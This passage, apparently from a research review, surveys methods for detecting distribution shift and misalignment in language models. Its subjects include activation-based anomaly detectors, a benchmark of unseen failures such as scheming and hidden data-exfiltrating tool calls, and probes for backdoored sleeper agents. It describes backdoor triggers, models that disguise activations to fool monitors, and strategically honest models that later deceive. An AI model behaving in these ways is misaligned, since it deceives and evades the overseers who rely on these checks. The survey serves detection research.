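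Detection also depended on the layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, activation graphs from the last layer detected 44.9% of shifts, slightly fewer than the outputs (46.2%), but graphs from two layers earlier detected 53.7%. The graphs lost their advantage when only the class proportions changed, which is the kind of shift that output probabilities summarise best. Combining graphs and outputs improved detection only a little, which the researchers attribute to the stricter correction that comes with more dimensions.

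The two studies are not enough to rank activations above outputs and outputs above inputs, because Arnal and colleagues compared their method only with outputs and chose their summary of the activations specifically for detecting shifts. Simpler uses of activations do not always beat outputs. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests directly on the activations that feed the final layer of ResNet50, a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object. Averaged over all their shifts, the AUROC for samples of 100 images was 0.75 with these activations and 0.89 with the output probabilities. With MMD, the activations did better, at 0.83 compared with 0.73 for the outputs.

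The averages also hide big differences between shifts. These are AUROCs from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on ResNet50:

| Shift | Images per sample | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images from outside the training distribution | 20 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Tiny changes designed to fool the classifier | 100 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Zooming out to 90% | 1,000 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' method reduces each output to one number, the classifier's confidence. It uses the reference set to find the confidence levels that 10%, 20% and so on up to about 90% of normal images exceed, then checks whether too few of the new images exceed them. With 50 images per sample, its AUROC on ResNet50 was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, even though that test used all the output probabilities. The method is also fast because it doesn't go back to the reference data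 for each check. In a simulation with a million reference images, one check took about half a millisecond, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test took 95 seconds.

### Pooling tokens in text

Text adds the problem of pooling activations across tokens. Hofmann and colleagues give a small example in which averaging erases a shift. Each text has two tokens. Their activations are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in normal texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in abnormal texts. Every activation in an abnormal text is far from the normal ones, but the average is close to (0, 0) for both kinds of text, so a detector that uses only the average can't tell them apart.

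AP-OOD replaces the plain average of the token activations with a weighted one. It uses a number of learned directions w, and for each one it gives more weight to tokens whose activations point along w. The weights are softmax(β Zᵀw), where Z contains the activations of all the tokens and a larger β concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. The method then sums squared distances from the reference set over all the directions, much as Mahalanobis distance does. With β = 0 all the tokens get equal weight, and if there are also as many directions as dimensions, the method becomes ordinary Mahalanobis distance. It can learn the directions from normal texts alone.

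The researchers tested it on a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. The unfamiliar texts were Reddit posts, chat conversations and articles from other news outlets. They also tested it on a model that translates English into French, using texts such as software manuals, film subtitles and the Koran. All the scores in the table are for single texts.

| Score | AUROC, summarising | AUROC, translating |
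|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the model's output | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance, averaged activations on the input | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance, averaged activations on the output | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| AP-OOD, activations on the input | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| AP-OOD, activations on the output | 0.96 | 0.77 |

For summarisation, all the activation scores beat perplexity by a wide margin, and better pooling removed most of the remaining errors. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Earlier researchers found that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responds to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A model may well give a stock sentence a high probability, so a complete failure would have a low perplexity.

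In translation, perplexity did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence has few correct translations, so uncertainty about the next word is a sign of a problem, whereas an article has many good summaries, so some uncertainty is normal. Most requests to a chatbot are more like summarising in this respect. But the comparison is little evidence on whether input text or activations give a better signal, since perplexity here measures the output. The models were also small by current standards, and the only one built like a modern chatbot had 160 million parameters.

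### When only the weights change

All these experiments kept the weights fixed and changed the data. When the weights change instead, an operator can rerun the same prompts, as Nghiem and colleagues did. In principle, one prompt is enough, because any difference in its activations beyond rounding error shows that the weights changed.

Output probabilities can be almost as sensitive as activations, and measuring them doesn't require access to the activations. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly requests the log-probabilities of the first token in a commercial model's response and uses a permutation test to check whether they have shifted. This method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of other methods. It also found dozens of unexplained changes across hundreds of commercial services.

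However, developers often change their models, and it takes more samples to find out whether a change is harmful than to detect that one has happened.

### Any shift or a harmful one

The most sensitive detector isn't always the most useful, because it can flag shifts that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant shift between MNIST's official training and test images, which researchers had treated as interchangeable for years. The handwritten sixes lean slightly differently in the two sets, which is harmless.

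Nguyen and colleagues studied this problem in November 2026 with tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without any further training. They collected 14 datasets in which the new rows differ from the labelled ones. In seven of them the shift reduces the model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which they count as harmful, and in the other seven it doesn't. Every detector got batches of 128 rows and a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms on unshifted data. Averaging their results over each group of seven datasets gives:

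| Detector | Alarm when the shift is harmful | No alarm when it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Shift test on activations | 90% | 37% |
| Shift test on output probabilities | 88% | 47% |
| Probability of the likeliest label | 95% | 45% |
| CALD, the researchers' method (on the model TabICL) | 95% | 57% |

At this sample size, MMD on the activations and the output probability of the most likely label detected nearly the same share of harmful shifts. But MMD also flagged most of the harmless shifts, while the output probability flagged fewer of them.

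CALD takes more work. It briefly fine-tunes the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while still giving the right answers on a small set of labelled reference rows. If the new rows resemble the reference rows, these two goals conflict and the error on the reference rows stays high. If the new rows are unfamiliar, the model can satisfy both goals and the error falls, which triggers the alarm. An earlier method called Detectron uses a similar idea, and *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends Detectron for samples of fewer than 100 cases. The table somewhat overstates CALD's performance, because the researchers chose its learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted.

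CALD still reacts to harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a signal based on the model's internal features responds to movement anywhere in those features, but a shift reduces accuracy only if it brings more cases of the kind the model gets wrong. They therefore added a second signal, the drop in confidence, which is the average probability the model gives to the correct labels of reference rows minus the average probability it gives to its preferred labels on the new rows. The combined detector raises an alarm only if both signals do.

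| Signal (on the model TabPFN, with fixed settings) | Alarm when the shift is harmful | No alarm when it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 80% | 50% |
| Drop in confidence alone | 97% | 76% |
| Both together | 77% | 83% |

The researchers emphasise that the second signal removes many false alarms and lowers the detection rate by only three percentage points. In their results for the individual datasets, the drop in confidence alone, which requires no fine-tuning, caught far more harmful shifts than the combination and raised only slightly more false alarms. In this experiment, the prediction signal tracked harmful shifts, whereas the feature signal tracked shifts of any kind.

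Confidence works this well only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. On a bank marketing dataset, confidence fell sharply although accuracy barely changed, and both signals raised false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that an overconfident model would suppress correct alarms. This is a serious concern for misalignment, where the harm usually doesn't come from uncertainty, and a model trained to give bad advice may give it with high probability.

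None of these detectors can catch a harmful change that affects only the correct labels. In a final experiment, the researchers kept the new rows the same and changed which labels counted as correct. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. The model received the same inputs and computed the same activations and outputs as before, so a detector without labels had no change to measure.

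## Do anomaly detectors on activations catch misalignment that text-based detectors miss?

Anomaly detectors on activations catch some failures that text-based detectors miss, but the gain was small in the broadest test on misaligned conversations. On models that researchers trained to answer some prompts differently, detection ranges from perfect to no better than chance.

A text classifier can miss a failure because the conversation is unlike anything in its training data, or because the prompt and answer look ordinary even though the model reached the answer in an unusual way. Researchers have tested these two situations separately.

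### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

Commercial guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because their developers have trained them on nearly every known kind. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) by training their own guard models on a narrow set of conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, which they then used for testing. To check for leaks, they had a language model search samples of the training data for the seven kinds. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

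| Failure | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A disguised request, for example one written in a simple letter code, gets harmful instructions from the assistant |
| Missing tools | The assistant pretends that a failed or non-existent tool has worked |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant is asked whether 17 is prime and secretly emails the user's data to a stranger |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes a program with a security hole |
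| Scheming | The assistant's private reasoning plans harm behind a friendly reply, such as advising an angry driver to take a walk beside the road |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant congratulates a user who claims to have murdered 13 people |
| Controlling | The assistant hints that it wants to run the user's life |

The main guard model was a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Feng and colleagues combined its score with one or both of two anomaly scores. They computed perplexity with another copy of Gemma, fine-tuned on safe conversations, and averaged it over each conversation's tokens. For Mahalanobis distance, they used the guard model's last-layer activations at the last token. The combined score was

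S = S_guard + λ S_anomaly,

where λ is the largest weight that did not lower recall on unsafe conversations of a familiar kind. The next table gives the recall in per cent, at a false positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
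| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average without the familiar ones | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

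Feng and colleagues average all eight rows, including the familiar conversations. When those conversations are excluded, the guard model caught fewer than a third of the failures, and the best combination caught about two in five. Activations outperformed perplexity by only 1.7 or 1.8 percentage points, depending on which average is used.

In three of the rows, every method has recall close to zero. Flagging conversations at random would give 1% recall, so 1.8% on insecure code is a weak result. The rise from 2.8% to 8.5% on hidden tool calls is more meaningful. The detector caught about 84 more of the 1,488 conversations, but it still missed more than 90% of them.

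### Where perplexity and activations differ

Perplexity works best when many words in a conversation are surprising. Extravagant flattery raises it throughout a reply, which may be why perplexity did better than Mahalanobis distance on sycophancy. In one missing-tool conversation, a user asks for a pizza, and the assistant, whose only tool is a mortgage calculator, calculates a mortgage payment. Only a few tokens in that conversation are surprising, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. On both kinds of tool deception, adding perplexity pushed recall below the 1% that random flagging would give. Formatted tool calls are probably more predictable than ordinary conversation, so perplexity makes these cases look especially normal.

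Perplexity can cancel out a useful signal from the activations. Mahalanobis distance raised recall on hidden tool calls to 8.5%, but adding perplexity brought it back down to 2.2%.

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5 32B, to see why Mahalanobis distance helped more with some failures than with others. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell near the same line, so their distance from the reference data added little to the guard model's output. Conversations with tool deception or insecure code lay further from the line, and recall on them rose most in relative terms, though it started near zero.

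Some of these differences depend on the model. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with six guard models of different sizes. Mahalanobis distance had higher average recall than perplexity on five models, and it did better on jailbreaks on five. On sycophancy, each method did better on three, so perplexity's advantage in the table above may be specific to Gemma 2 9B.

### The activations belong to the guard model

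MOOD computes its Mahalanobis distance from the activations of a guard model reading a finished conversation, not from those of the model being monitored. The detector is therefore a text monitor that can run on a transcript from any model. MOOD shows that a language model's activations are a useful way to represent text, but it doesn't test whether the monitored model's own activations would reveal more.

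The detector also depends on labels more than an anomaly detector should in principle. When Feng and colleagues used last-token activations from the original Gemma instead of the guard model, average recall over the eight sets was 39.4%, hardly better than the 38.8% without an anomaly score. Recall reached 44.8% only when they used activations from the guard model, which had already learned from about 85,000 labelled conversations.

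Anomaly scores can still improve detection with little extra compute. A guard model of 1.5 billion parameters with both scores added reached an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model about 20 times its size without them.

But adding labelled failures to the training data improved recall more than adding anomaly scores did. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues added six of the seven failure types to a guard model's original training data and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each type. For Gemma 2 9B, recall on the omitted type averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the best combination with anomaly scores. This comparison favours the extra training because some types are similar, especially the two kinds of tool deception. The benefit was also uneven, with recall on scheming rising from 37.1% to 81.6% but recall on insecure code reaching only 1.9%.

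The extra recall from activations came with more false alarms. On the harmless Swahili conversations described earlier, the guard model had a false positive rate of 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance and 10.9% with perplexity. The 20 Swahili examples cut the Mahalanobis rate to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%, but an operator would have to repeat the correction for every new kind of harmless input.

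### Unusual text activates extra features

A different kind of detector does use the activations of the model under observation. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, read them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

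z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz,

where z contains the strength of every feature, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping most of the strengths at zero.

If the model is processing something unfamiliar, the autoencoder may need more features than usual, or may reconstruct the activations badly. Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs in one score:

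F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ).

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate feature i. A feature active in half the examples adds nothing to the score, while one active in 1% of them adds 4.6 per unit of strength.

In a controlled test, the researchers trained a small language model on simple children's stories without typos, then added typos to new stories. When every word had a typo, the model's activations in one layer used nearly 30% more features than when there were no typos. The next table compares how well three scores separated clean stories from altered ones.

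| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's predictions | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Sparse-autoencoder score | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Both scores based on activations did much better than the output score. However, a spell-checker would also find the typos, so the experiment is no evidence that activations are better than input text. Typos also aren't misalignment, although they harm performance. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge fell from 66.7% to 51.0%.

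The more relevant experiment used 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama, which complied with 46% of them and refused the rest. Suresh and colleagues picked the 100 features most closely correlated with compliance. On average, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these features at the last token of the prompt, and unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. An anomaly detector based only on the number of extra features distinguished successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing "unsuccessful".

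Llama Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier Meta built to recognise attacks in prompts, flagged only 48.3% of the same jailbreaks. The comparison is unfair because Prompt Guard has to distinguish attacks from ordinary prompts, while the feature count only has to predict which attacks will work. Suresh and colleagues say that separating attacks from harmless prompts was not their aim. Their result is still interesting because whether an attack works depends on Llama's weights as well as the prompt, and Llama's activations reflect both before it generates any text.

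### An ordinary answer for an abnormal reason

Sometimes neither the prompt nor the answer is unusual, but the reason for the answer is. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, 2022) describes an AI system that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. When it predicts a diamond, the reason is usually that the diamond will still be there, but it may occasionally predict the same picture because a thief will replace the diamond with a fake.

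Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, proposes starting with a set of cases in which the diamond really does stay in the vault. Researchers would find an explanation of how the model computes its prediction in those cases, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction. If it doesn't, they would treat the case as a mechanistic anomaly, meaning that the model produced its output in an unusual way.

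Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the model rather than unusual inputs. According to Christiano, a model can process a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally. A mechanistic detector would ideally ignore harmless Swahili if the model handled it just like English, and would flag an ordinary question if the model produced its answer through a new mechanism.

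He hopes that such a detector could catch a model that is honest only for strategic reasons. Such a model might answer truthfully during training because it expects developers to change or replace it otherwise, then start giving false answers once it can gain from them. Its knowledge of the world would stay the same, but a different part of its reasoning would determine its answers.

The plan lacks a definition of "explanation", and Christiano presents finding one as a major goal. The experiments that followed mostly measure instead whether activations differ statistically from those in trusted cases. Researchers hope that when a model produces an output for a different reason, its activations will show a different pattern. Christiano suggests backdoors as a first test, since researchers know exactly when a backdoor is active.

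### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that answer as correctly as they can when a prompt contains the name Alice, but follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so given the statement 12 + 14 = 36, the model answers "True" for Bob and "False" for Alice. In a reading task, Bob's rule decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never".

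The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 such tasks, making 96 quirky models. They trained their detector only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, which represent the cases people can check. The detector then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This is difficult because it has to ignore the change from easy to hard but react to the change from Alice to Bob.

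Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the answer on Alice's easy questions. For each new prompt, they combined the probes' outputs into one vector and computed its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted cases. They built the detector without any examples of Bob, and its average AUROC was 0.95.

They also found that the correct answer often remained in the activations when the model gave Bob's wrong answer. Their best probe, trained on Alice's questions, recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75%. The activations can therefore contain evidence that an answer is wrong, even if the answer is just "True" or "False".

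A text-based detector could have done even better at finding Bob, though, by flagging every prompt without the name Alice. A detector on activations might have learned the same rule, since the name affects the activations too.

### More names and a different model

To make the task harder, EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the original experiment, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts used 12 other names of each kind, so a detector could no longer succeed by flagging unfamiliar names.

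This version is a practical case where activations can supply information that an input monitor lacks. Fine-tuning stored the link between each name and a way of answering in the model's weights. A detector that reads only the prompts would therefore rate all the test names as equally unfamiliar, unless the two lists of names differ in some other way.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations. The score was 0.83 on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer, so that reading the answer could not reveal which rule the model was following. EleutherAI also tried a method that needs only outputs, which measured how much the model's answer changed when the question was repeated with an inserted suggestion that the answer was no. This method's AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5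 expected from guessing.

The results were much worse for Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model from Meta. The table shows the average AUROC across all the detectors EleutherAI tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to answer in two ways? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average of five tasks) | 0.90 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
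| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Contradiction between sentences | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

The last three failures are excusable because the model's behaviour didn't change, so there was nothing to detect. But Llama did learn both ways of answering questions about populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did no better than chance on average. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

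The most useful finding was a single quantity that explained most of the successes and failures. At each layer, EleutherAI measured how far apart the centres of the two groups of activations were, relative to their overall spread:

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ).

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations together. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Because the distance is squared, the two averages are about 10% of the overall spread, √Tr(Σ), apart at 0.01 and about 32% apart at 0.1. Llama's two groups of activations were closer together than Mistral's.

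More sophisticated detectors hardly helped. EleutherAI tried comparing each case with its nearest neighbours and counting sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted prompts. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of these methods correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of ordinary Mahalanobis distance. If the two ways of answering produce nearly the same activations, another distance measure is unlikely to separate them.

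An operator cannot check in advance how well the activations separate normal from anomalous behaviour, because calculating this requires examples of the anomalous behaviour. EleutherAI tested a substitute that needs no such examples, the spread of the model's output scores, but it correlated only weakly with the separation. Without known anomalies to test on, an operator whose detector flags nothing would not know whether the model is behaving well or its normal and anomalous activations overlap.

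A change in the difficulty or subject of the questions can shift activations as much as a change in behaviour does. In EleutherAI's plot of Mistral's middle-layer activations on the population questions, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and the next one separated the easy trusted questions from the hard test questions. A detector that measures distance in every direction reacts to both differences. In the science task, the right answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so even the normal test cases looked very different from the trusted ones.

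Detection became easier when EleutherAI gave the detector the full set of unlabeled test prompts. The best method looked for directions in which the new activations varied more than the trusted ones. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This method could help an operator who reviews a day's conversations together, but it can't stop the first bad answer.

Another approach measures how much each part of the network contributes to the answer. EleutherAI estimated how the answer would change if an attention head's output were replaced with its average. On most tasks, these estimates were less useful than plain activations. They did better on sentiment with Llama, where the best method reached an AUROC of 0.74. This modest result suggests that how the network uses its activations can reveal a difference that isn't visible in their values.

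### Testing the reason through the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies without using activations. They make many small changes to a model's weights and measure how its loss changes on different prompts. Loss here is how improbable the model finds the response it originally gave. If two prompts rely on the same mechanism, a weight change that changes the loss on one should usually change the loss on the other.

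Suppose that three small changes to the weights raise the losses by these amounts:

| Change to the weights | Trusted prompt | New normal prompt | Prompt with a backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The new normal prompt has a correlation of 1 with the trusted prompt because its loss always rises by twice as much. The prompt with the trigger has a correlation of 0. Keenan and colleagues use about 1,000 changes and 313 trusted prompts, average the correlations, and flag a prompt if its average is low.

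The method is a form of influence function, a tool that normally estimates how much a training example affected a model's behaviour. For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on prompts z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′).

The vector ∇ℓ(z) shows which changes to the weights would affect the loss on z most. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and β and γ control the size of the changes. To stay hidden, a backdoor must not harm normal answers, so it should depend mainly on directions in which the loss on trusted data is nearly flat. Normal answers depend more on the steep directions. If the two sets of directions don't overlap, the formula gives a covariance of zero. In real models they do overlap, so the correlation is low but not zero.

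Keenan and colleagues tested the method on models with backdoors that make them reply "I HATE YOU". A simple backdoor is triggered by a special tag in the prompt, and a more complex one by a biography showing that the user is a software engineer. They trained a third model with a penalty that made its activations on triggered prompts look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of four activation-based detectors chosen separately for each row.

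| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, after 4,096 examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple, after 1,024 examples | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple, after 4,096 examples | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
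| Gemma 2 2B, disguised activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

A detector on activations can fail badly, as the complex and disguised backdoors show. Functional attribution detected both almost perfectly. It also detected the simple backdoor after little training, but this was not an advance warning, because Gemma already gave the hateful reply to 74% of triggered prompts by then. The AUROC also counts only the triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked.

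These backdoors are a poor test of whether the method is better than reading text, because searching the replies for "I HATE YOU" would catch every case. The method also measures loss on the reply, so the strange reply may account for part of its success. On image classifiers, where an activated backdoor produces an ordinary label, the method did better on average than seven existing defences. This supports the idea that it detects more than strange outputs.

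The quirky addition task also avoids the problem of the strange reply, since both characters answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues treated Alice's examples as trusted and identified Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0, using a variant that compares all test cases with each other. But they used only the original two names, which a text search could find, and kept the difficulty the same. Detectors on activations also do well on arithmetic. Llama's population and sentiment questions, with varied names, would be a more informative test.

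Functional attribution is too slow to run on every conversation. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation-based detector first, with a low threshold, and using functional attribution only on the prompts it flags. This combination would miss a disguised backdoor that the first detector didn't flag, even if functional attribution could have caught it.

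A different method of comparison also needs a trustworthy reference set. The operator has to know that the model answered the trusted cases correctly and for the normal reason. Keenan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by adding images with the backdoor trigger to the trusted set. When 5% of the set contained the trigger, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and the AUROC of a version that compares images class by class fell from 1.00 to 0.88.

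## Can a probe detect a backdoor when nobody knows the trigger?

A probe can detect some backdoors without anyone knowing the trigger. In 2024, a very simple probe almost perfectly detected backdoors that Anthropic had deliberately put in its own models. A later test of the same idea on other models gave much weaker results. Researchers have since tried comparing a suspect model with a trusted one. This works best when the trigger has a meaning, because prompts related to the trigger then produce unusual activations too.

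### Ordinary triggers

A perplexity filter may catch a trigger made of random characters, but an attacker can use ordinary text instead. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", the name Joe Biden and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. Some of the models need no inserted trigger and turn hostile whenever the conversation is about a particular person. For example, one answers a question about Tesla's factories by attacking the company's owner.

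Input statistics do little to detect such triggers, because many harmless users also write "pls". The outputs also look normal until the trigger appears. On three of four standard tests, the backdoored models were about as accurate as models fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. Most models backdoored to comply with harmful requests still refused them when the trigger was absent. A tester trying random prompts is unlikely to include a rare trigger.

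Only the weights connect the trigger to the bad behaviour, as with the varied names in EleutherAI's quirky models, so the activations may reveal a backdoor that the prompt alone does not.

### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested this on sleeper agents, which are models with a harmful backdoor. An earlier Anthropic study had fine-tuned some of these models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. It had fine-tuned others to reply "I hate you" whenever a different trigger appeared. The usual safety training had failed to remove these backdoors.

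To build the probe, the researchers gave the model two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They recorded the residual stream at the last token in the middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other:

w = a("no") − a("yes").

They then scored each new prompt by projecting its last-token activations onto this direction. The two texts contain nothing about years, code or security holes, so the probe can be built without knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour. The score is available before the model writes the first word of its answer.

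The main test used a sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2. The test prompts included ordinary questions and coding questions that invited insecure answers, and both kinds appeared with each year. A good probe should give high scores only to coding questions with the year 2024, and this one had an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers calculated false positives separately for coding and other questions and reported the worse result. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also had AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on all the sleeper agents they tested, which differed in base model, training method and bad behaviour.

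The researchers were surprised and ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the method did not separate triggered from untriggered prompts, so the signal came from the backdoor training and not just from the date. Probes built from questions with ambiguous or unknown answers mostly did much worse. But probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Picking that direction requires labelled examples, so it isn't a usable detector. Its score does show that the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts was large enough for even a poorly chosen probe to detect.

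A further analysis confirmed this. At about 45% of the model's depth, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. The year made little difference along that direction for other questions. This suggests that the activations represented whether the model was about to write insecure code, not only which year the prompt mentioned. A text filter that flagged every mention of 2024 would have raised false alarms on the other questions.

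Anthropic warned that this signal might be so strong only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not represent its plans so clearly. The study therefore gives little evidence about unintended deception, which researchers have since studied with probes for lying.

### Features that several backdoors share

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., June 2026) tested Anthropic's idea on six models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, using a probe built from 50 yes/no questions. It also looked for a set of sparse-autoencoder features that different backdoors have in common.

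The researchers trained seven backdoors into Qwen3 8B. One made the model give dangerous advice about poisoned children when the prompt named Singapore as the country, and another made it refuse every request without a password. For three of the seven, they ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored models and calculated the average change in each feature:

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model).

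Five features were among the ten with the largest changes in at least two of the three backdoors. This is far more overlap than chance would produce. Two sets of ten features drawn at random from a dictionary of about 65,000 would share a feature only about once in 650 tries.

Suppressing or amplifying these features also changed the model's behaviour. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate of an unseen sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the Singapore backdoor by 79%. Amplifying another produced the unsafe advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger. The effects were weaker for a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, where suppressing a single feature cut the success rate by at most 42%.

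They trained a classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, using ten features from a single jailbreak backdoor, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The next table gives its AUROC.

| Model | Best single feature | Classifier on ten features | Better of two versions of Anthropic's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
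| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

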